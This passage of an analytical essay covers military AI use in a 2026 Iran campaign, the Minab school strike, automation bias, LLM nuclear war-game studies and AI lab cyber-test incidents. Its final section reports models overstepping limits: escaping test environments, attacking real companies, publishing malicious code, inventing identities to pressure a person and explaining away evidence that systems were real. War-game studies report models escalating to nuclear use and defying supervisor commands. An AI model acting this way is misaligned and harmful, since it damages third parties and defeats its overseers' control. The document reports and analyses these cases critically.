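5. Strike: a crew fires the weapon. A cruise missile flies to coordinates that planners chose earlier, so its crew doesn't see the target and would not notice a playground.
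6. Assessment: analysts study new images to see what the weapon hit.

The formal human approval comes at the fourth stage. By then the officer is looking at a labelled point on a map, and the label may be based on a judgement that someone else made years earlier.

### What officials confirmed

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Stanley put the total at "upwards of 13,000" and credited Maven and a second data platform with making that possible.

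Stanley also testified that the two systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Later in the statement, he wrote that the time to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". He didn't define either measure. Finding a record or matching a weapon to a target could plausibly take seconds, but checking a building takes longer.

Admiral Cooper of Central Command confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data but did not name any, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes. Stanley's testimony doesn't mention Claude either.

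Most of what is known about Claude's role comes from anonymous sources. The Washington Post based its account on three of them, and The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted it. Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets". Both accounts could be right if computer vision and existing databases supply the candidate targets and Claude searches, summarises and sorts them.

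Other accounts give Claude a larger role than the Post's sources did. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and The Decoder describes a similar role. But 1,000 is the number of targets US forces struck. The Post's sources said the software suggested hundreds of targets, and Caine said that hundreds of the targets struck were "preplanned". The public evidence doesn't show that Claude chose the first day's targets.

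Leaders of the House defence committees were also unsure how AI was being used in the war, NOTUS reported in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

### Minutes per target

The first day had roughly three times as many targets as the campaign's average of 340 a day. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a figure of 5,000 targets in a day, which is probably how many the system can process, not how many were struck in Iran.

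The amount of checking each target could get depends on the number of reviewers. Central Command has not published that number, but reporters have given the sizes of two relevant teams. In exercises, the Army's Maven targeting cell had about 20 people. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one before the war, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the administration.

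If each reviewer works a 12-hour shift without a break and only one person reviews each target, the time per target is 720 minutes times the number of reviewers, divided by the number of targets that day.

| Reviewers | 340 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the civilian-harm team at the time) | 2 minutes | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 10 (the same team before the cuts) | 21 minutes | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
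| 20 (the Army's Maven cell) | 42 minutes | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |

Fourteen minutes may be plenty to review a missile launcher in the desert, but it is not much for a building in a town, where a careful reviewer would want recent images, the list of protected sites and some idea of who is inside. Requiring two people to review every target would halve that time.

These figures could be too low. Central Command probably had more than 20 people on targeting, and planners may have spent months on the preplanned targets. But the same staff also had to find targets, choose weapons and assess damage, so they could not spend whole shifts on review. Bloomberg's sources said work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes, which is in the same range as the table's figures.

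The comparison with 2003 is more worrying. On the same assumptions, the 2,000 people in the targeting cell for the invasion of Iraq could have spent 24 hours of staff time on each of 1,000 daily targets. Most of them were doing other jobs, and much of that work was drudgery that a machine does better. But a person who spends a day going through files and photographs sometimes notices things they weren't asked to look for.

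### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guards' navy, on land that had once been part of their base.

President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, but evidence almost immediately pointed to the United States. Just Security describes video, located by the investigative group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base that day, and fragments that matched a Tomahawk. No other country in the war is known to operate the missile. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report carried by OPB, cites an unnamed official as saying that by 11 March a preliminary Pentagon assessment had found the United States at fault.

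Counts of the dead differ. NPR reported at least 165 civilian deaths. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, 182 in total, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the total at about 180. In July, an Associated Press reconstruction, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), put the number of children at more than 100. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The lower figures for children may include only deaths that reporters could confirm.

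Central Command's officers drew up the strike coordinates from outdated data, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026). By 2017, the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which continued to list the compound as a military site.

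According to Bloomberg's sources, investigators found two failures besides the old intelligence. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, and nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The other failure was relying too much on AI under time pressure. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target, but it flagged nothing about Minab.

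In March, the Washington Post's sources, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thought an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause, and the unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. I don't think the later findings contradict these accounts. Nobody has shown that software mistook the school for a base, since the database already listed it as one. The software seems to have contributed because people trusted it to make a check it wasn't making. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", goes well beyond the findings in the article itself.

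Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir is right about its duties, someone at Central Command badly misunderstood what the product did.

Human Rights Watch said the strike violated the laws of war even if nobody meant to hit a school, because those laws require an attacker to take all feasible precautions. Checking a recent photograph was feasible. Semafor's military experts did not know whether anybody had asked for that check. Without it, officers relying on the old file had little reason to doubt it.

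No public account shows whether Claude processed anything about Minab, who approved the target, or how long that person looked at it. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, CNN reported, and an official blamed the later delay on years of failures and several layers of mistakes. Cooper said in May that the inquiry was "coming to an end". In October Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

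### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions unchecked, or of assuming that all is well when it makes none. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999.

The researchers had 80 students keep a marker on target in a simple flight simulation while watching gauges and responding when a reading called for it. One group had only the gauges. The other also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this second group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

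Sometimes the aid failed to announce an event that the gauges clearly showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. At other times the aid recommended the wrong action, and students followed it about 65 per cent of the time even though the gauges contradicted it.

The missed events resemble Minab more closely. Central Command's staff apparently assumed the file was sound because Maven had flagged no problem, much as the students stopped watching gauges they could read perfectly well. The students were undergraduates with nothing at stake, and trained officers may be more careful. But officers in the first days of a war are also tired and rushed, which the students were not.

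A language model could make the habit worse. Kane and Chaudhry worry that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference, because precise coordinates don't show that the underlying record is true. A coordinate for the Minab school could be accurate to the metre even if the record of what stood there was wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that supervision can become rubber-stamping, although the group accepts that there is a serious case for military AI.

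Automation bias also complicates the common defence that these systems make fewer mistakes than people do. The article *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), in Opinio Juris, argues that people and software produce the outcome together. A programme that is right 95 per cent of the time could still leave the pair worse at catching the other 5 per cent if the person stops looking. The pair may still make fewer mistakes overall. To find out, the Pentagon would have to test officers and software together, under time pressure, with some bad targets planted among the good ones.

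### The hearing of 16 September

Witnesses took this argument to Congress on 16 September. They testified that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, because the software shortens the time anyone has to step in (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their concern covered systems that identify and recommend targets for a person to approve, as well as weapons that choose their own targets.

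This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a bipartisan House body that holds hearings but cannot pass laws. The hearing's five listed witnesses included officials of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, and Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. No Pentagon official was listed as a witness.

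The military's reply therefore has to come from its leaders' statements elsewhere. Cooper has said that humans always make the final decision. Stanley told the House in May that Maven's engineers had studied how people decide under pressure and built tools that "amplify human judgment". At a Senate hearing at the end of April, Hegseth defended the use of AI in "targeting cycles", saying "we absolutely have to stay ahead", as Lee (2026) reports in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*.

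Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, supports using AI to help select targets because it processes data much faster than people do. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the important distinction is between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain".

Deptula's distinction is sound, but the witnesses were worried about its first half. A person can keep the authority to decide and still lack the time or information to use that authority well. A stronger reply would be that software saves time. If Maven finds and sorts the evidence in seconds, the officer has more time to think about it.

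That works only if commanders use the saved time for checking. In Iran they seem to have used most of it to hit more targets, since Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase in 2003. They had a real military reason to do so. The Post's sources said the speed reduced Iran's ability to strike back, and a missile destroyed on its launcher cannot kill American troops or people in a Gulf city. A slower campaign would have led to deaths too, and nobody has published an estimate of how many. But speed was less necessary for fixed targets, such as a naval compound that had been in the database for years.

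### Whether the approval worked

Requiring formal approval does seem to have kept the software from starting strikes by itself. None of the reporting on the campaign describes a strike that no human ordered.

Human approval failed to catch bad information at Minab. Whoever approved the target apparently had a file that described the site as military and software that did not flag the error. A second approver with the same file would not have helped, because catching the mistake required evidence from outside it, such as a current photograph or the analyst's note from 2019. A civilian-harm specialist was the person most likely to look for that evidence, and Central Command had only one left.

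Nobody can say how often approval failed elsewhere in the campaign, or calculate an error rate from the one known disaster among 13,000 targets, because no official has published a count of the other wrong strikes. The most useful missing number is the share of the software's proposals that officers rejected. If they rejected one in five, approval was a real filter, but a rate near zero would mean either that the proposals were excellent or that nobody was examining them.

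The Pentagon may not have good enough records to tell whether AI was used in a strike. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press. If investigators can't reconstruct what the software showed the officer, it will be hard to learn from another strike like the one in Minab.

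Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes that went wrong. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and another killed ten civilians there in 2021, seven of them children. She is right that careless targeting is older than Maven, but weak checks do more damage when the military puts a thousand targets a day through them than when it puts through fifty.

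Since the strike, Palantir has given Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. They could well catch another error like the one at Minab, provided the software can reach the databases where analysts record their doubts. But they also give hurried officers more reason to trust the system when it flags nothing, so someone ought to measure how often the functions fail. No senior review will require that measurement, because Maven only recommends targets and so seems to fall outside Directive 3000.09. The House committee's draft defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

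## War games and the rule that a human decides on nuclear use

Investigators could work out what went wrong at Minab by studying the strike itself. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no similar record of how AI advice might affect a nuclear decision. Researchers instead run war games in which language models play national leaders in invented crises.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an influential early war game with language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. One model at a time played all eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and most occasionally took violent or even nuclear action. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, but the researchers' concern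 about people is still relevant. They feared that leaders who came to rely on a model would carry out its proposals "with minimal deliberation", which would leave the model in charge in practice.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a longer and more demanding game in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while State Beta has a much larger army and a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

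On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced a move and privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. It had 30 steps to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time, and the side that chose the more forceful step gained territory. A side won outright if its lead became large enough. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side holding more territory won.

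The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear step, even a threat, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising the move by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

The table covers each model's 14 appearances, counting its game against itself twice. The wins leave that game out.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
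| Reached "tactical nuclear use" or higher | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threatened the enemy's cities or went further | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 (both through accidents) |
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. That category is too broad because it includes two higher steps at which a leader only threatens a strategic strike. Payne notes three cases in which a state could make such a threat without the full consequences of nuclear war, so the share of games in which somebody fired a nuclear weapon may be somewhat lower.

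All-out nuclear war happened three times in the war games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated the moves it had chosen. The blog post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the study for including those accidents in its totals for the models' behaviour. The objection is fair for all-out war, but it weakens the wider finding less, because in one of the two cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen to launch several tactical nuclear strikes.

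Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. In games without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every time it played a rival. A tester who ran only those games would have called it restrained, but it reached the nuclear level in every game with a deadline. In one of them, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. On the 19th turn, it launched nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

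Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. In a game against itself, it wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but still threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. Gemini called its unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait". Some of that unpredictability was in the script for State Beta's leader, though Payne had every model play both states and found that each model's style persisted.

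Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The mildest move was to return forces to their pre-crisis positions. For a model used as an adviser, this may matter more than the strikes. President Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey, and a model that never proposes concessions would omit that option. The threats usually failed, as opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

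### Where the escalation comes from

Some of the escalation came from the rules. The more forceful move gained territory, so a model that conceded anything would fall behind. In the first-strike scenario, Payne told the models that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, where losing meant the end of the regime, he told them that "all options must be considered". A person given the same instructions might also have used nuclear weapons, but the tournament had no human players for comparison.

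In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, tested a looser game. Their models could make any move and set their own goals, and they found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts gave that side an explicit objective to settle the border dispute on its own terms. The analysts ran each version only a few times and don't claim their results are conclusive.

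Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' escalation to the texts they are trained on. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing the threat. Training texts and instructions could both contribute, since a model might learn coercive habits from the texts and show them mainly when told to win.

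Other simulations have produced less alarming results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes games in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited and most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. First use tended to come when a leader was about to lose a war, rather than when the state was about to collapse. GPT-5.2 behaved similarly as its deadlines approached.

Results also depend on how researchers put the question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from CSIS and Scale AI, had eight models recommend a course of action in 76 crises, with real countries in the leader's role (*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

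The gap is striking because GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments. Part of the gap arises because a long game gives a model many chances to launch. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 28 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 per cent. The rules, the opponents and the deadlines presumably account for much of the rest.

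### Whether instructions help

If the set-up can make a model escalate, a different set-up might reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the Rivera experiment with a small model that had little safety training. In one version, they told it to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted. This cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and the number of nuclear actions fell from about six across ten runs to zero. Making the model's answers less random also reduced escalation, by up to 48 per cent.

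They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. The result is encouraging, because anyone can easily add a sentence to a prompt. But the experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always gave in would have scored well. The instruction also works only if somebody includes it, and a headquarters at war is more likely to ask how to win. Roughly that request set off the nuclear strikes in League and Dawson's game.

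Models don't always follow instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning ability didn't remove the problem. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

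Comparisons of models with human experts are few and rather old. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. In a 2023 game at George Mason University, by contrast, ChatGPT gave more cautious advice than the human team. The people playing China saw its caution as weakness and attacked Taiwan, so a low escalation score doesn't prove that advice is good.

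### What a game can show about an adviser

Payne is more concerned about models advising human strategists, which they already do and will do more as they improve, than about a model controlling the weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

War games are a useful stress test for a model that serves as an adviser. They can show whether it offers a way out of a crisis, whether a deadline or a change of wording alters its advice, and whether it gives the same advice twice. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. Two officers who asked the same question could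 therefore bring their commander conflicting advice.

The models' choices also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This is not necessarily a fault, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. But a planner who uses a model to predict what an enemy will do should know that its prediction may reflect the enemy's reputation.

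The chance of a real nuclear war depends on how often nuclear powers get into a crisis, who leads them, what their other advisers recommend and whether anyone consults a model. The games leave out nearly all of this, so these percentages are not estimates of that chance. As Panda and Reddie argue, a game between models produces data about models, and people still make the decisions in a real crisis.

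The missing experiment would put officers through the same crisis with and without a model's advice and count how often the advice changed their decision. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of this kind, and the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, recommends controlled war games to study AI's effect on nuclear decisions. However, the Pentagon might be using a different model by the time the results were out.

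### Warning, targeting and advice

AI can affect a nuclear decision long before anyone gives a launch order. In 1979 a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and told him 200 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski had two minutes to check the report and four more to wake the president, get a decision and start the response. With a minute left, the aide called back and said it was a false alarm. Michael Hirsh retells the episode in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), a Politico Magazine article that Kritik Bakis reprinted.

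Better software might have caught that error sooner. Rhombus Power, an AI company, told Hirsh that it had helped India see that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear preparation others could have mistaken it for. But software can also make a false alarm more convincing. If one program combines the data from every radar and satellite, an officer who checks a second screen may see the same mistake. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses satellite imagery, announced in June 2025 that Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". He wasn't describing nuclear warnings, but a nuclear crisis would probably begin with intelligence about ordinary forces.

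Targeting software could recommend targets for nuclear weapons, but it could also cause a nuclear crisis by recommending a conventional strike. Suppose a model ranks an enemy radar highly because the radar guides air defences, and an officer approves it as an ordinary target because nobody has noticed that it also warns of nuclear attack. The enemy could take the radar's destruction for the first step of a nuclear strike.

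Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and worked on the Rivera study, is among the experts who warn that it is getting harder to keep decisions about nuclear targets and escalation apart from decisions about conventional weapons. Hirsh gives several reasons. Some new missiles can carry either kind of warhead, so a defender can't tell which is coming. Early-warning sensors are used in both nuclear and conventional war. The Pentagon is also building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect the sensors of all the armed services. The Pentagon is looking for ways to keep this network separate from nuclear command, but its budget documents require it to develop the two "in synchronization".

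If Schneider and the others are right, a rule that covers only nuclear weapons applies too late, because a model that helps plan a conventional campaign can bring a country closer to the point where its president has to consider nuclear use.

Schneider also worries that commanders under time pressure would find it easier to accept an AI's suggestion than to challenge it. She has heard senior commanders ask for someone who could take the results of war games and, in a crisis, tell them the AI's solution. The experiments on automation bias support her concern. Payne's games suggest that a deadline may also make the model's advice more aggressive, just when the commander is least able to question it.

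### What the safeguards cover

On paper, American policy requires human involvement in more than the launch order. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" can include warning and advice, but an officer who passes on a machine's assessment without checking it still counts as a human in the loop.

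It is less clear how the Pentagon applies the promise. President Biden's 2024 framework repeated it as a prohibition, but none of the published prohibitions in President Trump's June memorandum concerns nuclear weapons. In 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as his group could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on bringing AI into nuclear command and control, and that Directive 3000.09 does not specifically cover nuclear weapons. A senior official replied only that the administration supports human control over nuclear weapons.

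Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, agreeing that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had previously rejected American calls for such a commitment. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made one in some form.

The Biden-Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves both countries free to use AI for warning, targeting and advice. It provides for no inspections, and neither government could easily check the software inside the other's command system. It may still do some good by weakening the case for an automatic response. Adam Lowther, a deterrence analyst, thinks the United States may need a system that would carry out the president's prearranged choices if it lost contact with him. He argues that a president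 with five minutes to decide might do worse than such a system. Christian Brose, head of strategy at Anduril, told Hirsh he wants AI "nowhere near nuclear command and control".

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would turn the promise about launches into law. It would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", the Arms Control Association reports. The ban would clearly stop a model from ordering a launch. Lowther's system is a harder case, because its defenders could argue that the president had made the decision in advance. The ban would not stop a president from ordering a launch because of a false warning from AI.

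Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, went further in a separate bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. The committee left that ban out. An earlier bipartisan bill, from 2023, would have denied federal money to AI that launches nuclear weapons or selects their targets without meaningful human control, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

Gillibrand's ban would close most of the targeting route, but someone would have to define where targeting begins. If Maven finds a missile launcher and a planner copies its position into a nuclear war plan, AI has arguably helped choose the target. A very strict reading could also forbid software that warns planners about outdated records, the sort of check needed at Minab. The ban would not cover a conventional strike on a radar that serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

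Neither ban was law by early December. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate still had only a committee version, according to Zack Cooper and Noah Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. The launch ban will take effect only if it is in the version the president signs.

Even together, the two bans would still largely allow AI to be used for warning and advice. Congress could hardly prohibit AI in both, since the same tools can catch false alarms. A narrower rule could require people to confirm any warning of nuclear attack by using a source that the same software has not processed. The Pentagon could also test each model it buys on the same crisis with and without a deadline. It could then keep the model out of crisis planning if the deadline changes its advice as much as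 it changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

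## Company models that broke into real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during exercises. These exercises were supposed to be imaginary, like a war game in which a model can launch a missile without harming anybody.

OpenAI made the first report on 21 July, saying that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and reported three more incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta disclosed one incident on 6 August, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Google confirmed three on 18 September, according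 to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). By then Anthropic had found a fourth case, from January, and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### What went wrong in the set-up

The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all happened in exercises run with the same contractor, Irregular, a San Francisco security company. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to fetch a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the information. For these tests, Anthropic had turned off the filters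 that block hacking in its released models, to measure what the models could do without them.

| Model | What it did | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Not the discovery that the company was real, which the model noted in all four runs before carrying on |
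| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library, then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it | The library removed the software within an hour, and the run later timed out |
| An Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Meta's model | Exploited a flaw in another company's service | Meta did not explain this in its August statement |
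| Google's Gemini | Entered three companies' systems while looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one | It stopped when it recognised that the companies were real |

Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered, according to Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

A separate incident in Britain is harder to blame on the test set-up, because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had given the models internet access on purpose. Mythos 5 still went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code.

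### From a set-up failure to a fault in the models

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been misinformed, so it "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company wrote much the same to Congress and later walked it back.

In September Anthropic concluded that the models had also been misaligned. It identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company admitted it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

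The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence about 1 per cent of the time.

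Anthropic's researchers also replayed the run from the moment before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the code library was real, the model wrote that the library might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It refrained from publishing the software only when it was told plainly that it was connected to a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of replays.

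Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed because the name matched and the company was within reach. The research model that stopped by itself probably did so by chance, since it continued the attack in most replays.

Anthropic produced these findings about its own product and relied on other AI models to grade many of the answers. But the findings are less flattering than its first account, which makes them easier to believe. Anthropic found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. So the incidents are not evidence of models turning on their makers, but the models did keep going when a careful person would have stopped to ask.

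### Exercises and operations

A military has more reason to worry about this than a software company does, because it runs both exercises and operations, often with the same people and software. The Army practised with Maven for years before Central Command used it in Iran.

Suppose a cyber unit rehearses an attack on a copy of an enemy's power grid and tells its AI agent that this is an exercise. The agent reaches the real grid through a connection that a contractor left open. A similar mistake in the companies' tests exposed some data, but this one could cut power to hospitals in a nuclear-armed country, whose government would have no reason to believe it was an accident.

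An agent can also mistake a real operation for a drill. Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that its surroundings were staged. An agent that makes this mistake may give less weight to civilians because it has concluded that they do not exist. More realistic training could make the mistake more likely. Testers make exercises lifelike so that the results are meaningful, but a model that has seen many lifelike exercises has less reason to treat lifelike detail as a sign of the real world.

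Military orders usually define targets and limits far more carefully than Anthropic's instructions did, and Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But in the company's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder to leave outside systems alone was the last thing it had read, and only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run. Rules of engagement that an agent reads only at the start may have little effect by the end. Repeating them before every step would be easy and might solve a good part of the problem, though nobody has shown that it works over a whole operation.

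Anthropic's other reassurance is that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. This applies less to armed forces than to the public. A unit that buys a model for offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed, presumably needs those filters loosened or removed, so its version would be more like the one in the tests than the one released to the public.

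### Why the usual way of testing weapons strains

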